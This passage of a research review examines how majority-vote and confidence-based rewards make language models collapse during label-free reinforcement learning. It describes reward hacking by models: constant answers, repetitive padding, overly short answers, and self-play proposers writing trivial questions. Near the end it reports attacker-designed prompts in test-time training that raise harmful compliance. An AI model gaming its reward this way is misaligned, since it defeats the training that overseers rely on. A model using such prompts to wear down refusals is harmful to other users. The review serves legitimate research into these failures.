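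Wrong-answer lock-in can't account for this, because the answer 1 can't have been the initial favourite on more than a small fraction of the problems. Each step used 16 problems, so accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or about half of the set. By step 1,200, shortly after the start of the second pass, most problems had had only one vote and one update, so a favourite answer gaining share over repeated updates on the same problem can explain very little of this run. Most of what the model learned about any problem, good or bad, must have carried over from other problems.

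The paper's October 2025 revision, which adds synthetic tasks, supports the same conclusion about the early phase. It reports that training at first improved the majority votes as well as the individual answers, so the model produced better labels for the next round. Sharpening alone could not do this, because it leaves the model's most common answer to each problem unchanged. The revision still describes the eventual collapse as sudden and complete.

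One conjecture is that the reward jumped rather than rising gradually because a constant answer is rewarded only when it wins the vote. If the model answers 1 in 2% of rollouts on every problem, 1 loses nearly every vote and training makes it less likely. But on a hard problem with scattered answers, three rollouts out of 32 can be enough to win, and 1 is also the correct answer to some problems. Each win makes 1 slightly more likely on other problems through the shared weights, which leads to more wins. Past some threshold, the process would sustain itself and spread quickly to problems on which the model used to agree on a different answer.

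The incoherent text is harder to explain. The KL penalty was evidently too weak to prevent it, but that doesn't explain what caused it.

Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice as large as the first model and had different pre-training, also collapsed on DAPO. But both models remained stable on an easier training set.

### Long runs tuned for stability

He et al. used the same reward to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems. They evaluated it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 with 32 answers per problem, and logged the majority-vote reward, the reward accuracy and the entropy of the policy's next-token distributions. Early in training, the model matched or slightly exceeded one trained with the answer key. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy both declined. Reward accuracy would be expected to fall as agreement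 grows on wrongly labelled problems.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the strength of the KL penalty, the number of rollouts and the mini-batch size across five intrinsic rewards to see whether better settings would prevent the decline. Training code usually splits the rollouts from one step into mini-batches and makes one update per mini-batch, so smaller mini-batches mean more updates on the same votes.

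Mini-batch size and the number of rollouts made a substantial difference, but performance eventually degraded under nearly all settings, and the choice of settings mostly affected how soon this happened. He et al. finally combined everything that had helped and trained for longer, but accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data.

Step counts in this run and Shafayat and colleagues' run aren't directly comparable, because four passes in 1,000 steps implies nearly 70 problems per step, against 16 in the earlier run. The small model had trained on some 70,000 problems, counting repeats, when it collapsed, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B had passed its peak before 10,000. The tuning probably explains some of the difference, but the model, the algorithm and the settings all changed at once.

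He and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect a fundamental limitation and not an engineering problem. Their summary of results makes the stronger claim that eventual collapse is inevitable once confidence no longer tracks correctness. The sweeps support only the weaker claim, because the pattern appeared in "nearly all" settings rather than every one, and the extended run used one small model on one dataset. A setting that survives its training budget might still collapse later, though. Tuning settings such as the learning rate or batch size seems unlikely to remove the problem, since they don't change which policies earn the highest reward.

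### How five rewards fail

The same project compared majority voting with four certainty-based rewards, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, and tuned each separately. In the table, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token generated there, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $H$ is entropy and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

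| Reward | Formula for one response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer matches the vote, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |

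The probability reward multiplies together the probabilities the model gives to each token, all of them below 1, so longer responses tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens gets a reward of about 0.37 and one of 500 tokens gets less than 0.01. Within a group of rollouts, the short response therefore gets the positive advantage, even though the longer one may contain the better argument. In the experiment, responses became shorter and entropy fell, so the model became more confident while leaving out the reasoning.

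The two entropy rewards are averages over tokens, which removes the bias towards short answers but lets the model raise its reward by padding. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its tokens have log-probabilities close to zero. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, and the model adds 800 repetitive tokens that average −0.01. The trajectory-level reward rises from −0.3 to −0.068, although the solution hasn't changed. Under the probability reward, the same padding would multiply the reward by $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003.

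He et al. propose to fix the probability reward by normalising for length, for instance by using the average log-probability. According to their table, however, that average is the trajectory-level entropy reward, and training with it ended in repetition. Dividing by length would therefore probably replace the probability reward's failure with repetition.

Majority voting avoids both problems because neither length nor wording affects the score, which is how He and colleagues explain its slower decline. The protection is only partial, though, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still produced incoherent text.

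Self-certainty is the puzzling case because its formula alone gives no reason to expect a gentle decline. It is also an average over tokens, so repetition should raise the reward here too, and it has no upper limit. If the model puts probability $p$ on one token and spreads the rest evenly over a large vocabulary, the reward for that token is about $-\ln(1-p)$, which doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 as $p$ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. The researchers attribute self-certainty's durability to the comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider less aggressive than maximising probability directly.

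Other experiments suggest that self-certainty is not especially safe. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried it on several Qwen and Llama models, and performance collapsed in every setting. The two findings are compatible, because He and colleagues claim only that self-certainty did not collapse within one pass over the data. One pass would have been about 250 steps if the batches were the same size as in their long run.

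### A collapse on a thousand science questions

Rahman and colleagues also trained with majority voting outside mathematics. One of their models, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on 1,024 questions from physics, chemistry and biology. Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each candidate question and discarded the questions that the model always or never got right. They used GRPO and evaluated the model on separate science benchmarks, averaging over 16 answers per question. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. They describe the policy as converging towards a single output to maximise agreement.

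This case weakens the conjecture that collapse requires a steady supply of new questions. With batches of 64, the model saw each of the 1,024 questions about 31 times in 500 steps, so it had ample opportunity to settle on a separate answer for each one. Filtering had also removed the questions it could never solve. The dataset was still far larger than the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so the number of questions may matter even if their novelty doesn't. But the run suggests that repeating a moderately sized dataset is not enough to keep the model stable.

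Incorrect labels alone don't seem to be the cause either. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen models on fixed labels, replacing some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. The models retained their gains in mathematics and science even when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. Fixed labels can't drift towards a constant answer because the model's later outputs don't affect them, whereas majority-vote labels change with the policy. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the noisy-label runs used 2,048 questions and 30% of their labels were still guaranteed to be correct, but it suggests that this feedback loop is more dangerous than the wrong labels themselves.

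### When agreement rises and accuracy levels off

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, once with majority-vote labels and once with the true answers, and plotted the majority share at each step. The share rose much faster with majority-vote labels and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy in that run then levelled off at around step 125 rather than falling.

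In the voting run, the majority share equals the average reward. If five of eight rollouts agree, both are 5/8. The share also rose in the run with true answers, which is more informative because the algorithm doesn't reward agreement there. A model that learns to solve a problem reliably will also give the same answer more often. Increasing agreement is therefore normal in successful training, and only its speed looked suspicious here. Yang and colleagues needed a comparison run with an answer key to judge that speed.

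They interpret the plateau as reward hacking, with the model favouring consistent wrong answers over correct ones. They also criticise Zuo and colleagues for treating "Lucky Hit" as evidence of useful negative feedback, and think the underlying consistency is a major reason training converges quickly and achieves little. The final scores give some support to this interpretation. With voting, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 7.5% to 22.1%, so if nearly all rollouts on each problem agreed by then, the model had settled on a wrong answer for most problems.

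But harmless sharpening would also produce this plateau. When groups become unanimous, the reward gradient disappears and the model stops changing, whether or not its answers are right. Accuracy had roughly tripled by that point, and Yang and colleagues report no later fall. It seems more accurate to describe this as wrong-answer lock-in on many problems and a real gain on others than as collapse, a term that better fits a model that answers 1 to everything.

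In the same paper, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AMC problems and recorded a confidence score for each rollout, based on how peaked the next-token distributions were. The scores rose more and more slowly during training and had practically stopped rising by about step 100. A developer could use this measurement without any labels to see when sharpening is nearly complete. It would not show whether the model has sharpened towards the right answers.

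### Models that write their own questions

In all of these runs, people chose the questions. In self-play systems, one model (the proposer) writes the tasks and another (the solver) answers them, and the two can be copies of the same model. Training can then also raise agreement by making the questions easier. If the proposer were rewarded more whenever the solver's answers agreed, it would do best by asking for 1 + 1 over and over. The reward would be high and the labels correct, but the solver would learn nothing.

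Developers of such systems try to block this in different ways. According to He and colleagues, R-Zero gives the proposer the highest reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%, and penalises repeated questions. SeRL filters tasks as they come in and does not reward the proposer. A 50% target rules out trivial questions, but a question can also split the votes evenly because it is ambiguous or has no answer. As the solver's answers to ordinary questions become more consistent, badly posed questions may become the easiest way for the proposer to keep the vote divided.

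Pu, Weng and colleagues argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the stability of self-play depends on two separate controls, the reward and the gate that decides which generated tasks enter the training pool, whereas most work on instability has treated it as a problem of reward design. Separating the two controls is useful for diagnosis. If the proposer drifts towards trivial tasks, every label may be correct and the solver's accuracy on its own training questions may be close to 100%. Only testing on a fixed set of outside questions would show that the solver had stopped improving.

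### Warning signs in training logs

A developer who trains without labels can still log many signals. The table lists the main ones, how they behaved in these runs, and where they can be misleading.

| Signal | Needs correct answers? | Behaviour in the runs | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | No | Jumped when Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed, and rose throughout the decline of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Also rises when the model improves |
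| KL divergence from the starting model | No | Jumped when Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed | Lock-in barely raises it |
| Token entropy | No | Fell in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and rose sharply in Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Can move in either direction |
| Response length | No | Fell under the probability reward | Says little about lock-in |
| Variety of answers across prompts | No | Only the answer 1 remained in Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Stays normal under lock-in |
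| Reward accuracy | Yes | Fell in Qwen3-1.7B-Base while the reward rose | Can start high because errors are scattered |
| Accuracy on separate questions | Yes | Fell in all four majority-vote collapses | Does not identify the cause |

A high reward alone is a poor sign of collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, the reward soon came close to 1 and settled at around 0.9, while accuracy on other questions held up. A sudden jump in both the reward and KL divergence is a more specific sign, and it accompanied the collapse on the full dataset.

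Token entropy is ambiguous because it covers all the tokens in a response, not only the final answer. He and colleagues found that entropy in Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell faster with majority voting than with the answer key. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the final answer became completely predictable while the text around it became nearly random, so token entropy rose sharply. A monitor that flagged only low entropy would have missed this second failure, which was the worse of the two. It would be better to measure the entropy of the final answers separately, both within each prompt and across prompts.

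Counting the distinct pseudo-labels in each batch is probably the easiest useful check, since the algorithm already computes them. A batch of 16 different competition problems should rarely have the same pseudo-label throughout, so the count would reveal a constant answer almost immediately, and might show it spreading before it took over. The check is less useful for multiple-choice questions, where B is the correct answer to many prompts.

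Another option is to check whether the reasoning supports the answer. Rahman and colleagues had a second language model classify each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, according to whether its reasoning was sufficient to justify its answer and consistent with it. They used this mainly to explain why some models memorise their training questions, but the classification requires no answer key. It should catch a model that writes "espionage" and then answers 1. It would probably miss lock-in, because a wrong answer can follow consistently from a wrong argument. It also depends on the second model's judgement.

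Lock-in and real learning still look alike on these signals, since both show high agreement, low entropy, modest KL divergence and a normal variety of answers. To tell them apart, the developer needs some correct answers, though not necessarily many. With 50 labelled questions and one response to each, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A collapse to nearly zero would be obvious, but a decline to 36% couldn't be distinguished from sampling noise. Measuring that decline would take thousands of responses to a much larger set of questions.

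A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the majority vote caused it, because accuracy can also collapse when the reward involves no vote. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* reports this in Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on competitive programming with a binary reward from a code grader. The fraction of problems they solved on the first attempt peaked within tens of updates and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. The paper attributes the fall to over-optimisation within a single task. These models got worse on the metric they were optimising, whereas in agreement hacking the reward stays high or keeps rising while accuracy falls. A developer therefore needs both the reward and accuracy curves to tell the two apart.

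The thresholds for any such alarm would have to come from other runs. All the majority-vote collapses described above occurred in Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on questions with short, checkable answers. They show that collapse can happen under ordinary settings and in more than one laboratory's code, but not how often it happens, whether a much larger model would collapse later or not at all, or whether the same warning would appear in its logs. A more capable model might start with better votes, but it might also find a constant answer sooner, and these runs of small models can't show which effect is stronger.

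## Experiments on when collapse happens

The runs described so far differ in model, data, batch size and length, so comparing them can't show which condition causes collapse. He et al. also varied conditions one at a time, and the number of training questions had the clearest effect.

### The number of training questions

Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with the majority-vote reward separately on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO. Every run had 600 updates on batches of 32 problems, so the runs differed only in the number of problems and how often each was repeated.

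| Problems | Passes over the data in 600 updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

The team repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds. The model never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512. On 32 problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1 while the reward that the true answers would have given stayed high, so the model's answers became more consistent without losing accuracy. The limit lies between 128 and 512 problems for this model and these settings, but could be quite different for others.

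The same paper compares one pass of training on each of four complete datasets, ranging from roughly 8,000 to 56,000 problems. The runs on the two largest showed clear reward hacking, and the runs on the two smaller ones did not. But at 64 problems per batch, one pass takes about 125 updates on the smallest set and 875 on the largest, so training on the larger sets also lasted up to seven times as long. Duration does matter, since Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse on MATH's 12,000 training problems only when they continued past two passes, or about 1,500 updates at their batch size.

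The collapse on 1,024 science questions, described in the previous section, fits the pattern. It was a constant-answer collapse, and the two responses that Rahman and colleagues print from step 846 both end in 0. In one, the model correctly calculates that it needs 68.4 grams to prepare a sucrose solution, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, wrote incoherent text before its constant answer, so collapse can wreck the reasoning or leave much of it intact. When much of the reasoning is intact, near-zero accuracy is a poor measure of what the model can still work out.

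Test-time training uses small question sets by design. In separate runs, He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, with all 40 in every batch, and on the full DAPO set with the same batch size. On AMC 2023, the majority-vote reward and the reward from the true answers both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy improved on those problems and on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on. In the DAPO run, performance rose and then fell, as before.

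Other test-time runs had similar results. Shafayat et al. report that test-time training raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the test questions, so some of the majority answers must have changed from wrong to right. Yang et al.'s run on AIME 2024 also levelled off without collapsing. He et al. call test-time training a safe application of intrinsic rewards. That seems right if "safe" means that accuracy doesn't collapse, but Yang et al.'s model still got most of the questions wrong.

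### Why small sets might stay stable

This is partly because unanimous groups produce no reward gradient. He and colleagues use no KL penalty by default, so a model whose answers agree on every training question practically stops changing. But with 16,384 problems, nearly every batch contains questions that the model has hardly seen and still answers inconsistently, so the reward keeps pushing its answers towards agreement.

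A rough estimate, not taken from any of the papers, gives one possible reason for where the limit falls. In the single-problem checks of the convergence theorem, the majority share took up to 50 updates to pass 98%. If every problem needs about 50 visits, a set of 32 problems would pass 98% after 50 updates and a set of 128 after 200. A set of 512 would need 800, but the model collapsed on it within 600. The match could be a coincidence, because the checks used 1,024 rollouts per step instead of eight, and in a larger set each update also changes the model's answers to the other problems.

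He and colleagues hypothesise instead that small training sets cause localised overfitting. With 32 problems, even perfect overfitting teaches the model only isolated facts, whereas a large set forces changes that affect everything it does. Their evidence is that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 updates on 32 problems, and twice that on 512.

This is weak support. A factor of two hardly suggests two different kinds of change, and the higher divergence could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The unit is also unclear. The paper's formula sums the divergence over a whole response. But by the earlier lock-in calculation, a total of 0.057 would mean that the starting model already gave its final answers about 94% of the time, which is implausible for a small model on competition problems. The figure is therefore probably an average per token,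 in which case the "stable" model's divergence adds up to 57 over a 1,000-token response, which is not a small change.

Training on 512 problems in batches of 512 could separate some of these ideas, because every update would cover every question, as in the AMC 2023 run. If the model remained stable, the cause of collapse would be the many updates between repeats of a question. If it still collapsed, the cause would be the number of different questions.

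The model also collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem. In one pass over DAPO, it collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but did not collapse with eight or fewer. This is surprising, because a larger vote is a more reliable measure of what the policy favours. He et al. suggest that more rollouts also strengthen the majority signal. Unanimity may contribute too, because a unanimous group produces no gradient. When the top answer has a 90% share, a group of eight is unanimous 43% of the time and a group of 32 only 3% of the time, so larger groups keep producing gradients for longer.

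Reusing old votes was far more damaging. With each batch of 64 problems split into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

### Training on wrong votes

If training only amplifies what the model already favours, the outcome should depend on whether its first answers are correct. He et al. tested this on 25 randomly chosen problems from MATH-500, training a fresh copy of the model on each problem for 100 passes with eight rollouts per pass. They rewarded each response by its average log-probability instead of by majority vote. They tracked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

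Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct in only 3 of the 25 cases, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong. The three exceptions are consistent with sharpening because many different arguments can lead to the same final answer, but greedy decoding follows only one of them, so the greedy answer can differ from the answer with the most total probability. According to the paper, the direction of the change depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

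Effects on other problems were less intuitive. The team picked six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two problems outside the training set. The model's answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right. However, training directly on these two problems had produced the same change, so the model's confidence already favoured the correct answers. The problem on which its answer had changed from right to wrong would have been a harder test.

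A larger experiment had a similar result. The team sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained on these problems, using the majority answer from eight rollouts as the label. In a few early steps, one or two of the labels were correct. After step 100, every label was wrong. The majority-vote reward converged as usual, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

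This is puzzling because, once the labels were all wrong, the reward only ever favoured wrong answers. There are at least three possible explanations, and the experiment doesn't separate them:

- **Sharpening spreads to other questions.** Training may make the model less random in general, which helps on any question where its favourite answer is right. This is the explanation that He and colleagues prefer.
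- **The model learns the format.** A base model often fails to finish a response or to mark its final answer. Rollouts without a usable answer rarely win a vote, so training would discourage them even if the winning answer is wrong.
- **The model needs very little from the reward.** Some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, so the content of the labels may hardly matter.

One useful check is whether accuracy rises above that of the starting model's majority vote, which should not happen if sharpening is the whole explanation. Another is a control run that rewards any response with a readable answer, which would show how much of the gain comes from format.

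Wrong votes were not enough to cause collapse in this run. The model collapsed every time it was trained on the random set of 512 problems, even though that set presumably had many more correct votes. Correctness may matter more on large sets, since the model trained on the easiest third of DAPO did not collapse.

### Differences between models

Collapse also depends on the model prior. He et al. trained two Qwen and two Llama models on DAPO with the majority-vote reward. Each pair had a base model and one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. Reward accuracy in the Qwen base model fell to near zero by step 200, but the fine-tuned Qwen model stayed above 0.8 throughout. The Llama base model failed by step 40, while its fine-tuned counterpart improved at first and collapsed later.

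The base models started with higher token entropy than the fine-tuned ones, but their more varied policies did not protect them from collapse. The researchers conclude that entropy can't predict how long a model will train before it collapses.

A wider comparison of 11 models gave some support to the idea that preparation in mathematics helps. Among the Qwen models, the mathematical and fine-tuned versions kept the majority-vote reward between 0.3 and 0.6, while the base and general instruction-tuned versions reached 1.0 by step 180. All the Llama models eventually collapsed, but the instruction-tuned version lasted longest, so the order differed between the two families.

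In both pairs of models compared, the smaller one stayed stable longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. The paper suggests that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. They may also be quicker to find any policy that earns the reward, including a bad one. These results are evidence against the idea that size alone will prevent collapse, but two pairs of small models are too few to predict what would happen at the scale of current frontier systems.

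Rahman and colleagues found the same dependence on mathematical training. In their runs on 1,024 questions, only the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting without later collapsing, and it did so in both mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

They looked for a property that could explain this, starting with the common idea that failing models explore too little. They used a language model to group responses by line of reasoning, then calculated how evenly the responses spread over the groups. For this analysis they trained models on eight mathematics problems with true answers, which makes memorisation easy to see. Llama reached its maximum reward after about 55 updates, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. Llama's responses stayed more diverse than Qwen's, but it still did worse on new problems.

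Reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether a response's reasoning supports its final answer, separated the two better. Many of Llama's correct answers on the training problems came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

The finding is less general than the paper's summary implies. In science, nearly all models had high faithfulness, and on a set of algorithmic graph puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equal. In those two domains, the better model stood out only when the researchers measured diversity among faithful responses alone. The language models that judged faithfulness also disagreed on some responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 between one pair of judges and 0.65 between another, which is decent but leaves room for error. These measurements also come from training with true answers, so they are only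 indirect evidence about majority voting.

### Changing the model before reinforcement learning

Rahman and colleagues altered a single model, Llama3.2-3B-Base, in a two-by-two experiment, because Qwen and Llama differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the cause. They continued pre-training one version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left the other unchanged. They then fine-tuned each version twice, separately, on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, once with long reasoning traces and once with only the final written solutions. The table shows how the four resulting models performed on separate benchmarks when trained with the majority-vote reward.

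| Starting model | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces | Fine-tuned on final solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Modest gains | No gain, or a decline |
| Base with continued pre-training | Largest gains | No substantial gain |

Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, which served as a reference, stayed flat or declined. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces was therefore necessary for a substantial gain, and continued pre-training increased the gain but could not replace the fine-tuning. Training on only eight problems with true answers produced the same pattern. Fine-tuning on the traces also raised faithfulness and made the reward take longer to level off.

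This is the best evidence available here that preparation can make majority voting work in a model on which it previously failed. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness is the reason. The traces probably also changed response length, the accuracy of the first votes and how well confidence tracked correctness, any of which could explain the gains. Fine-tuning on the traces also used roughly 1 billion tokens, compared with 0.27 billion for the solutions. The researchers call this difference negligible beside the 52 billion tokens of pre-training, but that comparison does not apply to the two versions without the extra pre-training.

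The preparation also depended on verified answers, since the researchers kept only traces that ended in the correct answer. The reinforcement learning used no answer key, but the model had just been trained on 43,500 of these checked solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that majority voting would work in a field where a developer has no checked answers.

### Measuring a model by how long it lasts

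He et al. propose using the timing of collapse to measure the model prior. A developer choosing a base model for RLVR often has to train every candidate in full to see which gains most. The proposed shortcut is the Model Collapse Step, the step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%.

They tested it on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they measured the gain on AIME 2024 from one pass of ordinary RLVR on DAPO. Models that collapsed later gained more. The collapse step predicted this gain better than a common alternative, which subtracts the share of problems a model solves in one attempt from the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

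To save time, the experiment used a separate update for each problem in a batch, which speeds up collapse but largely preserves the ranking. The seven models then collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Because three collapsed within 22 steps and four lasted more than 100, the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. Seven models are too few to show whether the measure ranks candidates reliably within a group, which a developer choosing among several good ones would want to know.

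The token calculation assumes 7,000 tokens per response and eight rollouts per problem. Full RLVR on 17,000 problems for seven models then takes 6.66 billion tokens. The collapse runs total 662 steps of 32 problems, or 1.19 billion tokens, which is 5.6 times fewer. The reduction is about 38-fold for the model that collapsed at step 14 but only 2.7-fold for the one that lasted 195 steps. The test has no natural end for a model that doesn't collapse, like the fine-tuned Qwen model above.

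The paper also lists the absence of ground-truth labels as an advantage. This conflicts with the definition, because computing reward accuracy requires the true answers. A developer without an answer key would need another sign of collapse, such as a batch whose pseudo-labels are all the same, and would have to check separately whether the timing of that sign predicts anything.

The researchers say that the measure's predictive power rests on their convergence theorem, but this is also doubtful. Under the theorem, every question keeps its first majority answer, so reward accuracy would end at the initial label accuracy, which should be well above 1% for any model worth training. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if nearly all rollouts on nearly all questions agree on a wrong answer, which is what a constant answer produces. The Model Collapse Step therefore seems to measure how long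 a model can train before it collapses to a constant answer. Why this should predict gains from verified rewards is an open question. The comparison of model sizes offers a way to test whether it does. If the measure holds across sizes, Qwen3-1.7B-Base should gain more from RLVR than Qwen3-4B-Base, which would be surprising.

### Harmful and open-ended prompts

All of these experiments used questions with short answers. A deployed system that trained on its incoming prompts would also receive requests it should refuse. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, mixed harmful requests into a set of AMC problems, with 60 requests for every 100 problems. They trained five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on this mixture and measured how often each model complied with other harmful requests from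 the same source.

They conclude that training amplifies whatever the model already does, so a model that mostly refuses will refuse more and one that mostly complies will comply more. Across the 15 combinations of three request sources and five models, compliance fell in 13, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Training on the mathematics problems alone changed compliance by at most 6 percentage points in 14 of 15 cases.

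The first half of their conclusion fits these results better than the second. In three combinations, the model initially complied with more than 70% of the requests. Compliance rose from 82% to 94% in one, slipped from 90% to 88% in another, and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

This is probably because the algorithm takes the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Khattar and colleagues use this to explain why the shift towards refusal was the stronger effect. Training amplifies the most common ending, so refusal can win the vote even when most responses comply. A different rule for reading answers might have made the same models less safe.

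The harmful requests also reduced how much training helped with mathematics in all 15 combinations, even though the researchers trained the models for longer so that they saw as many mathematics problems as before. The Qwen models still improved on their starting accuracy, but the Llama models ended below theirs in eight of nine cases, and one fell to zero. The smallest Llama model often wrote that a question was a classic problem with the answer 0.

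This looks like the start of a constant-answer collapse. It happened with only about 130 prompts, close to the number with which He and colleagues saw stable training, so using few prompts is not enough to keep a model stable, at least when many of the prompts have no short answer to vote on.

When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instructions instead of harmful prompts, the three models they tested again gained less in mathematics, and all three became more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers think the reward strengthened instruction-following in general. Alternatively, voting on the last word of an open-ended reply may give nearly arbitrary labels, which could weaken both earlier safety training and mathematical skill.

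They also report that an attacker can design prompts that make a model more compliant, even if it refuses most harmful requests at the start, and that simple filters were not enough to prevent this. Unlike in ordinary use, a harmful prompt in test-time training changes the model's weights, so it can also affect the answers other users receive.

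## Comparisons with training on correct answers

Accuracy may rise during majority-vote training because of the votes, or because almost any reward might have raised it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires runs that differ only in the reward. Several teams have used such runs to compare voting with an answer key, and one team also tried rewards that contained no information about correctness.

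### SRT and an answer key on three training sets

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each reward on three problem sets (DAPO, MATH, and 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023) and tested every run on separate competitions.

On the MATH and AIME training sets, training with majority-vote rewards reached the same peak accuracy as training with the answer key, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, the run with the answer key kept improving slowly after the voting run had collapsed. The voting run's best score was about 75% of the final score with the answer key.

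The 75% is a share of the total score, which includes the accuracy the model had before training. At its peak, training on majority votes had roughly doubled that accuracy. If the doubled score is 75% of the score with labels, training with labels must have raised accuracy to about 2.7 times its starting value. Voting therefore produced about 60% of the improvement that labels did.

Comparing peaks also favours voting, because a developer would need some labelled questions to find the peak and know when to stop. When training used the answer key, the last checkpoint was a good one.

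### TTRL's scores

Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each benchmark's test questions. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after training, averaged over 16 responses per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
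| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking off) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large. The paper claims that accuracy on AIME 2024 at least doubled for all six models, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by only 74%. Yang and colleagues got a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B in their own run on the same 30 problems. The changes on GPQA are smaller, ranging from −1.4 to +4.9 points. One possible reason is that GPQA is multiple choice, so wrong answers can't vary as much as they do on AIME, and fewer rollouts get the right reward by chance when the label is wrong.

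Results vary more outside the Qwen family. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already had extensive training in reasoning, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct gained 10 points on MATH-500 but fell from an already very low 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

To get an upper bound, the team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true test answers. The two accuracy curves were close throughout. This is impressive, but MATH-500 favours a close match. A model that ends at 83% accuracy must have had correct majority-vote labels for most of the questions, at least late in training, and the two rewards are identical wherever the label is correct. AIME 2024 would be a harder test because label accuracy there rarely exceeded 50% during training.

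Reward accuracy on AIME 2024 nevertheless stayed above 75%. If half the labels were wrong, at least half the rollouts on the mislabelled problems still got the right reward, so the model had not settled on the wrong answers even after 80 passes over the data. This may be why TTRL looked so stable, and longer training might have looked worse.

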